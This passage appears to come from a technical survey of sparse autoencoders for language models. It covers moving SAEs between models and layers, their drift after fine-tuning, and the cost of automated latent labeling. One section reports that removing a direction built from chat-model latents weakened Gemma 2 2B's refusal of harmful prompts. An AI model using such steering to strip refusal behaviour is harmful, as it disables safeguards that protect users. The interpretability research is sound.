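Every warm start between models described so far relied on the new model inheriting the old one's weights. A newly pretrained model has its own coordinates, so copying the old SAE unchanged won't work. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) first translated the SAE into the new model's coordinates, then continued training it.

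### Translating an SAE with two affine maps

The method assumes that both models represent many of the same concepts as directions, arranged in much the same way. If so, an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset) should turn one model's activations into a good approximation of the other's. Let z be the old model's activation for a token and x the new model's activation for the same token. The team fits one map in each direction:

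z ≈ Px + p

x ≈ Qz + q

One could then convert x to the old coordinates, run the old SAE and convert the reconstruction back. The extra steps are unnecessary, because the maps combine with the SAE's own weights. In the first section's notation, the translated SAE has

W′ = WP, b′ = Wp + b

D′ = QD, c′ = Qc + q

This is an ordinary SAE for the new model, with the same latents in the same order.

In the first section's example, swapping the activation's coordinates left every latent below the threshold. The map P would be the same swap, which turns the third encoder row from (0.6, 0.8) into (0.8, 0.6). On the swapped activation (4.2, 3), the third latent again reaches 5.16, and the reconstruction is as good as before.

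Between real models, the maps are only approximate. Chen and colleagues fitted them by minimizing the squared error in both directions, plus the error left after a round trip. They used about 200 million tokens of web text, counting both passes over the data. In each of three same-family pairs of models, they moved the smaller model's SAE to the larger model. They matched a chosen layer of the smaller model with the layer of the larger model whose activations had the strongest linear relationship to those of the chosen layer.

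### Quality before further training

The table compares each SAE's results on its original model with those of the translated version on the larger model, before any further training.

| Models | Explained variance | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M → Pythia-160M | 83% → 48% | 0.36 → 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small → GPT-2 medium | 89% → 61% | 0.08 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B → Gemma 2 9B | 79% → 58% | 0.50 → 0.85 |

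These losses are much larger than when a Mistral-7B SAE was moved to the chat model, which lowered explained variance by about 7 points once outliers were excluded.

Part of the loss comes from the difference in width. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions and Pythia-160M's have 768. The directions translated from Pythia-70M therefore cover at most 512 of the 768 dimensions, and the SAE misses everything in the remaining third. Further training can remove this restriction.

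The smaller model's activations also contain less information. Feeding translated activations from GPT-2 small into the upper layers of GPT-2 medium gave a cross-entropy of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium on their own. The map therefore preserved almost everything useful from the smaller model but couldn't add the information that only the larger one computes.

### What the 50 percent saving measures

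Chen and colleagues measured the saving by training TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, some from random weights and others from the translated SAE, and comparing the compute each needed to reach a given level of explained variance. At levels around 90 percent, the SAEs that started from the translated one needed 30 to 50 percent fewer FLOPs, even after counting the FLOPs used to fit the maps. The paper's headline figure of 50 percent is therefore the top of a range, and it applies to around 90 percent explained variance on a single small model.

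Fitting the maps took 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, about 1 percent of the 1.2 × 10¹⁷ that the paper gives for a full training run with about 32,000 latents. The compute needed to fit the maps doesn't depend on the dictionary's width, so it would be about 9 percent of a full run with 4,096 latents. The team found the method less worthwhile for small dictionaries.

The paper's published compute and token budget are inconsistent. The paper describes a full run as 4 billion tokens, which would take about ten times the stated FLOPs by the dense formula. The stated FLOPs correspond to about 490 million tokens, or 120,000 batches of 4,096 activations. One of the two numbers is probably wrong, but the error should hardly affect the percentage saving because it would apply to both kinds of run.

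The estimate also assumes that activations from both models are already available. Running the two Pythia models over the text used to fit the maps would take about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, five times as much as the fitting. The new model's activations can be reused to train an SAE, but the old model's are needed only to fit the maps.

The method also requires an existing SAE. Training the Pythia-70M SAE took 8.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, more than the method could save on the larger model. This doesn't matter if the model being replaced already has an SAE, but training a small model's SAE only as a starting point would be wasteful.

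The advantage may shrink in longer runs. The team fitted reconstruction error as a power of training compute. For Pythia-160M, the exponent was −0.16 when training started from random weights and −0.14 when it started from the translated SAE. For GPT-2 medium, the exponents were −0.15 and −0.10. The translated SAEs start ahead but improve more slowly, so the fitted curves eventually meet. The team considers these fits approximate, partly because it lacked the compute to estimate the error that remains however long training lasts.

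GPT-2 medium, with about 350 million parameters, was the largest model in these training comparisons. The team tested the translated Gemma SAE only before further training, so we don't know how much training translation saves for models with several billion parameters.

### Which latents transferred badly

To find out what kinds of latents transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences five times, keeping the grammar but replacing the content. They classed a latent as structural if it fired on every version, as a latent for nouns following "the" would. They classed the rest, including one for geometric concepts, as semantic. They then compared each latent's estimated effect on next-token predictions in the two models.

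Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while many semantic latents transferred very well and others badly. The team suggests that larger models use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific concepts and represent grammar much as smaller models do. Structural latents also fire more often, so errors on them have more influence on the fitted maps.

The classification is rough. For example, a latent for the word "But" counts as structural because the rewrites keep that word. The test also used the translated SAE before further training, and that training might repair some of the bad latents. Still, anyone relying on a latent for a particular topic would need to check it individually after the move.

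Dead latents also carry over. To keep the compute estimate simple, the team omitted the loss term that revives them, and the translated SAEs ended up with more dead latents than those trained from scratch. Restoring the term might fix this, but the team didn't test it.

Chat models may need different data for the maps. The team excluded special tokens, such as the markers between conversation turns, from the data and suspects this is why steering vectors for following instructions transferred poorly between chat versions of Gemma 2.

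There is some evidence that descriptions could carry over. During further training, the translated latents rotated less than latents that started from random weights. The team also chose latents that detected a concept in Pythia-70M and used their translated versions in Pythia-160M. Once refitted, classifiers based on the translated latents performed almost as well as ones based on an SAE trained for Pythia-160M. However, the team didn't test written descriptions on the new model.

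### From one layer to the next

Moving an SAE between neighboring layers of one model is easier. The layers share a residual stream, so they have the same width and much of the same coordinate system, and the SAE needs no map. *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the twelve layers of Pythia-160M. It is a separate paper from *Group-SAE*, though the two teams overlap.

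They first trained an SAE with 6,144 latents for every layer, using 1 billion tokens each. They then fine-tuned copies on the next layer (forward transfer) or the previous one (backward transfer) for up to 500 million tokens. They scored the results on a scale based on cross-entropy, where 0 means no better than the neighboring layer's SAE without fine-tuning and 1 means as good as the SAE trained from scratch for that layer.

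| Direction | Average after 100 million tokens | Average after 500 million tokens | Range after 500 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.49 to 1.01 |
| Backward | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.43 to 1.10 |

Most of the improvement came within the first 100 million tokens. Moves between layers 5 and 6, in either direction, have the lowest scores, but these are misleadingly low because the neighboring layer's unchanged SAE was already almost as good as the one trained from scratch, which left very little room for improvement.

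Ghilardi and colleagues propose training SAEs from scratch on every second layer and initializing each of the others from a neighboring layer's SAE. Training all twelve SAEs from scratch takes 12 billion tokens. Their scheme takes 6.6 billion if each transferred SAE gets 100 million tokens, a saving of 45 percent, or 9 billion if each gets 500 million, a saving of 25 percent. The main text claims savings of 42 percent for forward transfer and 46 percent for backward transfer, but the appendix it cites supports only the range of 25 to 45 percent.

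The scheme can't save more than half the training tokens, because half the layers always need a full run. It also doesn't reduce the work of collecting activations, since those layers still need a billion tokens each. Including collection lowers the saving to between 20 and 36 percent, by the first section's formulas. Passing one SAE along all twelve layers would need only 2.1 billion training tokens at 100 million per move, but the team always started each transfer from an SAE trained from scratch, so the effect on quality is unclear.

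Human raters judged 32 latents from each SAE and found no significant difference in interpretability between the transferred SAEs and those trained from scratch. Many transferred latents kept the index and meaning they had in the neighboring layer's SAE, especially the most interpretable ones. That could reduce labeling work, but the team warns that inherited latents might prevent the SAE from finding concepts specific to its new layer. They also advise caution at the last layer, where the transferred SAE's directions differed most from those of the SAE trained from scratch.

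Layer transfer doesn't use the old model, so it could reduce the cost of training a new SAE suite after a fresh pretraining run, such as Gemma 3's.

### Why another model's SAE saves less

| Starting point | From scratch | With the head start | Reduction per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's SAE, for the chat model | 800 million tokens | 5 million tokens | 160-fold |
| Previous checkpoint's SAE | 300 million tokens | 15 million tokens | 20-fold |
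| Neighboring layer's SAE | 1 billion tokens | 100 to 500 million tokens | 2- to 10-fold |
| Smaller model's SAE, translated | Compute to reach about 90% explained variance | 50 to 70 percent of that compute | 1.4- to 2-fold |

The differences in the table look larger than they are because the studies measured success differently. Chen and colleagues compared the compute needed to reach the same explained variance. The Mistral-7B experiment didn't require equal quality, and its saving would probably have been smaller if it had.

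Even so, starting from another model's SAE should save less compute than starting from an SAE trained on the same model before fine-tuning, because the SAE needs larger changes. An affine map introduces errors, and a map from a narrower model doesn't cover all of the new model's dimensions. The map also can't supply latents for concepts that only the new model represents. Further training has to correct these errors and fill these gaps, and it uses most of the compute.

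### Successive generations of a model family

Someone replacing a model would often want to move an SAE from one generation to the next, for example from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. There seems to be no published test of stitching between generations. Chen and colleagues' model pairs differ in size but share training data and a tokenizer. Two generations could have the same activation width, which would leave no uncovered dimensions, but their training data would probably differ and their tokenizers might too.

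*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) studied translation between languages in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, using each model's own SAEs. In each model, 22 latents appeared in all four of the study's search settings, but only one of them improved translation across most of the languages tested. That was latent 5717 at layer 10 in Gemma 2 2B and latent 2456 at layer 20 in Gemma 3 4B. Finding a similar latent in Gemma 3 therefore took a new search.

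Some model generations may be similar enough that a dictionary can move between them without a map. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) took the weight changes from fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and added them to Llama 3.0, and the new skills carried over. This probably wouldn't work if the two models used unrelated coordinates, so it is worth testing a Llama 3.0 SAE unchanged on Llama 3.1 before training anything.

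Newer methods try to connect models from different families. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one set of latents for four models of about 1 billion parameters each, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. The shared latents explained 80.3 percent of the variance on average, compared with 83.1 percent for separate SAEs. Researchers can add models later without changing the latents or their descriptions, but each new model needs an encoder and decoder as large as an ordinary SAE's, so the main saving is probably in labeling.

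Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, also reduce the training needed. They map several models' activations into a shared space of 3,072 dimensions, where all the models can use one SAE. A new model needs only a pair of linear adapters, and the quality of the connection nearly leveled off with 10,000 text positions.

The method doesn't suit every model. Before training, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate model's activations to those of Llama-3.2-3B and tested whether the map could pick out the matching text from 4,096 options. Each map succeeded either at least 90 percent of the time or at most 5 percent of the time, and the team kept only the models in the first group. An owner could run a similar test before deciding whether to move an SAE or train a new one, but a model can pass and still lose information. OLMo-2-7B did. Its activations have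 more dimensions than the shared space, and only 73 percent of their variance remained after they were mapped into that space and back, compared with about 97 percent or more for the other models.

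## Keeping the old dictionary after fine-tuning, or adding latents to it

The old SAE may still be usable without changes after fine-tuning. In the Mistral-7B experiment, the unchanged SAE still explained 60.9 percent of the variance in the chat model's activations, excluding a few outlier tokens. That figure doesn't show whether the latents still fire on the text in their descriptions. If the old SAE has gaps, its owner can keep the existing latents and train a few extra ones. An owner who also controls the fine-tuning can penalize the model for moving away from its SAE.

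### What a frozen SAE registers after a small fine-tune

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving arithmetic problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and tool calling, in which the model writes structured calls to other software. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope 2 and stayed frozen.

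During training, Chopra repeatedly ran each copy on held-out examples of its task and compared it with the original model, token by token. One comparison used the raw activations, and the other used the latents' strengths (the list f(x) from the first section). The table gives the cosine similarities at the end of training for SAEs with 262,144 latents.

| Task | Training examples | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, latents | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, latents |
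|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The largest gap is at layer 22 after MultiNLI training, where the activations have a similarity of 0.960 and the latents only 0.557. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the latents, but its results table and discussion give 0.557.) The latents' similarity was 0.602 after 1,600 examples and was still falling when training stopped, so a longer run might have lowered it further.

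Chopra takes the high similarity of the activations to mean that fine-tuning barely disturbed them. But when two vectors of equal length have a similarity of 0.960, the difference between them is 28 percent as long as either one, which is a bigger change than the score suggests. The score can also understate changes if all activations share a large constant part, which raises every similarity. The SAE subtracts a constant offset before encoding, so its latents depend more on what varies from token to token.

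Activation similarity is also a poor predictor of latent similarity. At layer 22, tool calling had slightly lower activation similarity than WildJailbreak, but its latents changed much less.

These results come from one small model and 100 test examples per task, or 13 for tool calling. The study also didn't test random changes of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the drop any small disturbance would cause. Most importantly for an SAE's owner, Chopra didn't test reconstruction. Kutsyk and colleagues had found the same average similarity, 0.96, between Mistral-7B and its mathematics version, yet the old SAE still explained 58 percent of the variance there. A low similarity between latents therefore doesn't show that the SAE has stopped working.

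### How a small shift switches latents

Latents can change more than activations because each one has a threshold. Suppose an SAE has two latents with the similar directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder rows equal the decoder directions, the offsets are zero, and both thresholds are 4.9. Fine-tuning moves the activation for one token slightly:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (3.4, 3.6) | (3.6, 3.4) |
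| First latent's input | 4.88, off | 4.92, on |
| Second latent's input | 4.92, on | 4.88, off |
| Reconstruction | (2.95, 3.94) | (3.94, 2.95) |
| Squared error | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.998, but their latent vectors have a similarity of zero because no latent is active in both. The reconstruction is exactly as good as before.

In a real SAE, dozens of latents are active on a token and many are well above their thresholds, so the similarity falls only partway to zero. If every active latent had the same strength, a similarity of 0.557 would mean that about 44 percent of them had been replaced. Changes in strength also lower the similarity, so the true share could be much smaller.

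To see which latents switch on or off, Chopra also shifted 500 of the original activations by one standard deviation along each of the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations. When a direction switched unusually many latents, he took the ten that switched most often, looked them up on Neuronpedia, a public site with descriptions of latents, and had GPT-5.4-mini sort them by topic.

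Some of the latents had little to do with the task. In the MultiNLI test, four of the ten latents at layer 22 had descriptions about programming. The sample is small, but it is a reason not to limit checks to latents about the fine-tuning topic.

His claim that safety training mainly affects early layers has weaker support. It rests on 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 in the WildJailbreak test. Because he took ten latents per direction, those totals only show that three directions qualified at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

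### Accurate reconstructions and outdated descriptions

A frozen latent always responds to the same activations, but fine-tuning the model changes which text produces them. A latent's description is a claim about that text, while reconstruction quality depends on how well the SAE handles the activations themselves. The description can therefore go out of date even if the SAE still reconstructs activations well.

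As an extreme example, suppose fine-tuning swapped a model's activations on medical and legal texts, so that every medical text produced the activations that some legal text used to produce, and the reverse. On an equal mixture of both, the SAE's explained variance and L0 would not change, but every latent description that mentioned medicine or law would be wrong.

Real fine-tuning is less drastic, but Galichin and colleagues found large changes in which latents fire. On the tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed most, they divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either. The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on the model and layer. If each model had 100 active latents, the two would share about 18 to 67 of them. Because the old SAE still tracked the chat model on those tokens, they call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning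 mostly changes when existing latents fire and adds few new ones.

Their test case was refusal in Gemma 2 2B, which the chat model has and the base model lacks. They ran both models on harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the latents at the last token before the response. For each model, they picked the 64 latents whose average strength rose most on harmful instructions. Only 5 of the 64 were the same in both models, although both used the same SAE.

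They then tested whether the latents they had picked in the chat model affected its behavior. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls refusal. The team approximated this direction by combining the decoder directions of each set of 64 latents, then removed each approximation from the chat model's activations or added it to them.

| Direction built from | Similarity to the true refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful prompts after removal | Refusals of harmless prompts after addition |
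|---|---|---|---|
| Latents picked in the chat model | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |
| Latents picked in the base model | 0.34 | About 70% | Under 5% |

Before any change, the chat model responded safely to all of the harmful prompts. Removing the direction built from the chat model's own latents weakened refusal as much as removing the true direction, so the old dictionary contained latents that matter for refusal. A search for latents related to harmful requests in the base model would have missed most of them.

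However, the chat model's prompts ended with its conversation markers, while the base model's ended with a plain line break, so some of the difference between the two sets may come from the format instead of the fine-tuning. Running the base model on the chat format would help separate these effects. The 64 latents also account for only about a quarter of the squared length of the refusal direction. The rest may involve other latents in the dictionary, or something the old SAE can't represent, so the experiment doesn't rule out new features.

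A latent that fires on new text doesn't always need a new description. Suppose a latent is described as "apologies" and now fires just before the chat model refuses a request. The description may still be correct, because the chat model is about to produce an apology and the base model was not. If the latent fires on harmful requests whether or not an apology follows, the description is outdated. Galichin and colleagues showed that the latents fire in different places, but didn't test whether the old descriptions still applied.

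Running the old and new models on the same text and comparing how strongly each latent activates would at least show which latents behave as before. Those latents can probably keep their descriptions, as far as the text covers them, but someone would have to read examples for the rest. The comparison takes one run of each model over a sample of text and no SAE training.

Fine-tuning an SAE can largely restore its reconstruction but still leave individual latents less useful for monitoring. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) studied Pythia and Gemma models trained on their own output. Unchanged SAEs became steadily less reliable, especially in later layers, and fine-tuning them largely restored reconstruction. In Pythia, the SAE's full set of latents still carried the information needed for the test tasks, but individual latents carried less of it. The results for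 Gemma varied with the layer and the measure.

Reconstruction scores are weak evidence even without a model update. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with baselines whose encoder or decoder was frozen at random values. The baselines matched the trained SAEs on cross-entropy, although their explained variance was lower. Good cross-entropy after an update therefore doesn't show that an old SAE is better than a partly random one.

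### Adding latents for what the old SAE misses

When the old SAE's latents are still useful but it has gaps, the owner can keep it unchanged and train a second, smaller SAE to capture what it misses. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) did this for specialized text in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They kept the language model the same, so their results show how well the method handles new text and only suggest how it would handle new weights.

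The old SAE reconstructs the activation x as x̂ and leaves an error, e. The second SAE reads the same activation but learns to predict the error:

e = x − x̂

final reconstruction = x̂ + ê

Here ê is the second SAE's output. The second SAE's decoder has no constant offset, so it adds nothing unless one of its latents fires. Training changes only the second SAE's weights.

The team trained one such SAE for each of three kinds of text: chemistry, Russian and United Nations debates. Each had 1,024 latents, with about five active per token, and a training budget of 1 billion tokens. One of the old SAEs was the team's own, trained for Qwen2.5-7B, and the other was a public one from *Llama Scope*.

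For Qwen, explained variance rose from 57 to 72 percent on chemistry and from 46 to 73 percent on Russian. It changed by less than 1 percent on general text. Using all three additions together had little further effect on either general or specialized text.

The next table compares other ways of adapting the Qwen SAE to the debates, all with the same token budget.

| Method | Explained variance, general text | Explained variance, debates | L0, debates |
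|---|---|---|---|
| Old SAE, unchanged | 71.9% | 69.5% | 56 |
| Second SAE trained on the errors | 71.9% | 77.4% | 61 |
| New latents inside the old SAE, old ones frozen | 71.6% | 77.4% | 64 |
| Old SAE with its 1,024 most changed latents from fine-tuning | 71.9% | 70.3% | 57 |
| Fine-tuning the whole SAE | 51.5% | 85.0% | 50 |

Fine-tuning the whole SAE gave the best result on the debates and the worst on general text, where the SAE also needed 81 active latents per token instead of 50. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data reduced this trade-off, but the second SAE still offered a better balance. Someone who will use the SAE on only one kind of text might reasonably prefer full fine-tuning.

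Training a second SAE separately was only slightly better than adding latents to the old one. On chemistry and Russian, adding latents to the old SAE explained slightly more of the variance, but more latents were active per token. Both methods help mainly because they keep the old latents unchanged.

#### What the extra latents cost

The second SAE is small, but the team still had to run the language model over a billion tokens. The formulas in the first section give an estimate for the Llama version, which uses activations from about 24 layers into the model and an old SAE with 32,768 latents.

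| Step | FLOPs for 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Collecting activations | 9.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Running the old SAE to find its errors | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Training 1,024 new latents | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Total | 1.03 × 10¹⁹ |

Fine-tuning all 32,768 latents on the same tokens would take about 1.13 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so adding latents saves less than a tenth of the compute. Adding latents takes about 160 times as much compute as the fine-tune in the Mistral-7B experiment, which used only 5 million tokens.

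A much shorter run might do harm. Koriagin and colleagues found that a second SAE trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could lower explained variance on general text by up to 31 percent, but that the interference became negligible beyond 200 million tokens. They recommend checking performance on general text throughout training, since scores on the specialized text alone wouldn't show the damage.

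The larger saving is in labeling. The owner has to describe only the 1,024 new latents, 3 percent of the number in the old dictionary. The new latents also seem at least as easy to describe as the old ones. In one test, a language model used each description to predict which passages would activate the latent. The average score was 0.75 for the new chemistry latents and 0.67 for a random sample of old ones. However, the test used chemistry text for the new latents and general web pages for the old ones, which may explain part of the difference.

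They also checked that the new latents weren't copies of old ones. For a new latent that fires on hydrogen chemistry, the most similar old one was about personal relationships.

#### Using the method after a model update

After a model update, the old SAE would make errors both because its dictionary lacks some concepts, as in the experiments on specialized text, and because the update had moved directions that the dictionary already contains. The second SAE cannot separate these two kinds of error, so it might use many of its latents to correct old ones. Those latents would improve the reconstruction, but they would be hard to describe, and the owner would learn little from them about what the model had learned.

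The result might depend on the layer. At layer 7, Chopra found that a single direction accounted for 68 to 89 percent of the variance in how fine-tuning changed the activations. A handful of new latents could in principle cover most of such a change. At layer 22, the leading direction accounted for only 17 to 33 percent, so the second SAE would have more to learn. However, a few outlier tokens like those in Mistral-7B could produce the high figures at layer 7, and the paper doesn't mention excluding them.

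The additions can't repair outdated descriptions either, so the owner still has to check the old ones.

### Training the model to stay close to its SAE

A developer can also keep the model close to the SAE during fine-tuning. Several methods from 2026 do this, mostly to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. None is designed to keep latent descriptions valid, but they show how far fine-tuning can preserve latents while the model still learns.

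In *SAE-FD*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on eight tasks in sequence. After each task, they saved the model's activations on 200 examples. During later tasks, they passed both the saved and the current activations through a frozen SAE and penalized differences between the results. On Llama 2 7B, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.46 points by the end of the sequence, compared with 18.5 points after ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate timing test on Vicuna-7B, training this way took 1.85 times as long.

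They also tracked how well the frozen SAE reconstructed Vicuna-7B's activations. Explained variance fell from 94.65 percent before the first task to 90.29 percent after the eighth. The unexplained share therefore nearly doubled, though the team considers the decline modest. They don't give the same measurement for a model trained without the penalty, so we can't tell how much the penalty helped.

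Their SAE was also unusual because they trained it on only one activation per example. That gave at most 16,000 activations from the eight datasets the paper lists, fewer than the SAE's 32,768 latents. The penalty also compares the model with its own state after earlier tasks. By then, a latent may already have moved away from the behavior in the original model that its description refers to.

Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, specify which latents may change and by how much. They first measure how strongly a new task uses each latent in the original model and turn this into a score m between 0 and 1. During training, they measure each latent's drift d, the average change in its strength. In the version that stores no data from earlier tasks, the penalties for each latent are

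protect = (1 − m) × max(0, d − s)²

guide = max(0, m × g − d)²

The constant s is the drift allowed for latents the task doesn't use, and g is the minimum drift required of those it uses most. If s is 0.2, an unrelated latent that drifts by 0.15 has no penalty, and one that drifts by 0.5 has a penalty of 0.09. Training adds weighted averages of both penalties to the ordinary loss. Without the guide penalty, the model could avoid the other penalty by learning very little.

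On the same eight tasks, Gemma 2 9B averaged a final score of 0.539 with this method and 0.379 with ordinary fine-tuning. Each training step took 11 percent longer with this method. It stores only 197 kilobytes per task because it keeps one score per latent, for SAEs with 16,384 latents each at three layers.

It protects latents only partly, because they can drift by up to s without penalty. Ning and colleagues set s at the 90th percentile of the drift they saw in unrelated latents during ordinary fine-tuning on the first task, so nine tenths of those latents had stayed within the limit without any penalty. The limit therefore mainly restrains the few latents that would change most.

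The method can also miss drift. A latent below its threshold has a strength of zero, so the activation can move along that latent's direction without any measured drift until the latent switches on. Training could therefore change activations in ways the SAE doesn't register, and the latents would look stable while the reconstruction got worse. An owner should still measure explained variance after this kind of training. The version that stores activations from earlier tasks largely avoids the problem by comparing latents before the threshold applies.

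All of these methods require an SAE that fits the model to begin with. Ning and colleagues found that the public SAEs for the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B explained only about 57 percent of the variance on their data, so they trained a new one that explained about 90 percent. The low figure seems to conflict with *Llama Scope*'s finding that its SAEs lost almost no quality on the chat model. But Koriagin and colleagues measured explained variance of between 55 and 67 percent for a *Llama Scope* SAE on specialized text in the base model, so the low figure may have more to do with the text or the SAEs themselves than with chat training.

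The most direct evidence about latents comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP with a penalty for changing which latents it used. The original SAE left at most 25 percent of the variance unexplained with either this penalty or a standard one that doesn't use an SAE, so a developer may not need an SAE-based penalty to preserve reconstruction. The SAE-based penalty did keep more of the original latents in use, with an overlap of 0.78, though the model changed how strongly it used them.

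A description such as "sailing ships" can remain accurate when a latent's strength changes, since it covers only what the latent responds to. But a monitoring rule that raises an alarm above a certain strength may no longer work as intended, and the owner would then have to reset the alarm level. With Ning and colleagues' method, the scores m offer a starting point for checking descriptions and rules, because they identify the latents that training pushed to change.

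## EleutherAI's labeling pipeline: the price of relabeling latents

A new or changed latent is of little use until it has a description, and dictionaries contain far too many latents for people to describe them all by hand. Researchers therefore use automated interpretability, in which one language model writes a description of each latent and another tests it. The best-documented system comes from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, which announced it in July 2024 with a list of prices. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version, whose code is public under the name delphi.

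### From activations to a scored description

The pipeline first runs the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of general text and records where each latent fires. A latent that never fires in this text can't get a description. When the text was cut into pieces of 256 tokens, an average of 15 percent of the latents in Gemma Scope's 131,072-latent SAEs for Gemma 2 9B never fired. That fell to 5 percent with pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train those SAEs. After chat training, the text should probably include conversations, since some latents may fire mainly there.

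For each latent, the pipeline then gives a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, marking the tokens that activate the latent and listing their activation strengths. The model returns a short description of the latent. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B.

The description depends on which passages the model receives. For one latent, the passages that activated it most strongly led to a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths showed that the latent also fires on "buff" and "Buffy", and the resulting description did much better in testing. For another latent, which fires on text about food and leftovers, the weaker passages obscured the pattern and led to a vague description.

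The last step is scoring the descriptions. In detection, a language model receives the description and five passages at a time, and predicts which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens fit the description. A common score for both is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples, so random guessing gives about 0.5.

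The two tests catch different mistakes. One latent's description was about verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the marked verbs matched it, but only 0.43 on detection because it omitted the contexts in which the latent fires.

### Why simulation costs more

The older method is simulation, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 to test descriptions of neurons. The scoring model predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

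Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of each method for 100,000 latents, using 100 passages per latent. The estimates exclude the cost of writing the descriptions.

| Method | Input tokens per latent | Output tokens per latent | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
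| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation puts a blank after every token in the passage and reads the model's probabilities for the numbers 0 to 10 at each blank. This takes one pass but requires access to probabilities inside the prompt, which providers of the leading closed models don't offer. Without that access, the model has to make a separate prediction for each token, which raises the number of input tokens nearly fivefold.

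Because simulation is expensive, researchers usually run it on few passages, many of them the latent's strongest examples, so it often misses descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions only "stop" could still get a high simulation score if "stop" follows one of those words in nearly all the test passages.

### The price per latent

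In its 2024 post, EleutherAI put the price of labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. The first Gemma Scope suite has more than 30 million latents, over twenty times as many.

| Method | One latent | 131,072 latents | 30 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | $0.0009 | $114 | $26,000 |
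| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.0057 | $743 | $170,000 |
| Earlier methods | $0.13 | $17,500 | $4 million |

The two lower prices seem to cover very little testing. The post lists separate prices for writing a description with Claude and for scoring it on five passages, which together come to $8,900 for 1.5 million latents, close to the headline figure. Five passages are too few to learn much about an individual latent.

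Using both detection and fuzzing on 100 passages raises the price for 30 million latents to about $380,000 with Llama and $3.5 million with Claude, nearly all of it for scoring. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing descriptions with Llama costs $200 per million latents. This looks too low, because the 40 passages alone contain 1,280 tokens per latent, which would cost about $440 per million latents at the Llama price implied by their scoring estimates. Even at the higher figure, testing a description by detection costs more than ten times as much as writing it.

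These figures can be updated by multiplying the token counts by current prices. According to the 2024 post, writing a description takes about 960 input tokens and 30 output tokens. If a small model costs $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, writing the description and running detection on 100 passages would cost half a cent per latent, or about $150,000 for 30 million latents.

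About 70 percent of the input for detection is the same instructions and worked examples, repeated for each batch of five passages. If the provider charged a tenth of the usual price for repeated text, the total would fall to about $71,000. A model that reasons at length before answering would cost more because it produces many more output tokens.

Published prices from 2026 vary widely. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to write descriptions and GPT-5 mini to test them, partly on 250 real passages per latent. This cost about $0.0235 per latent, so labeling 30 million would cost $705,000. Newer models have not made labeling cheaper for everyone, because some teams have chosen stronger models and more thorough tests.

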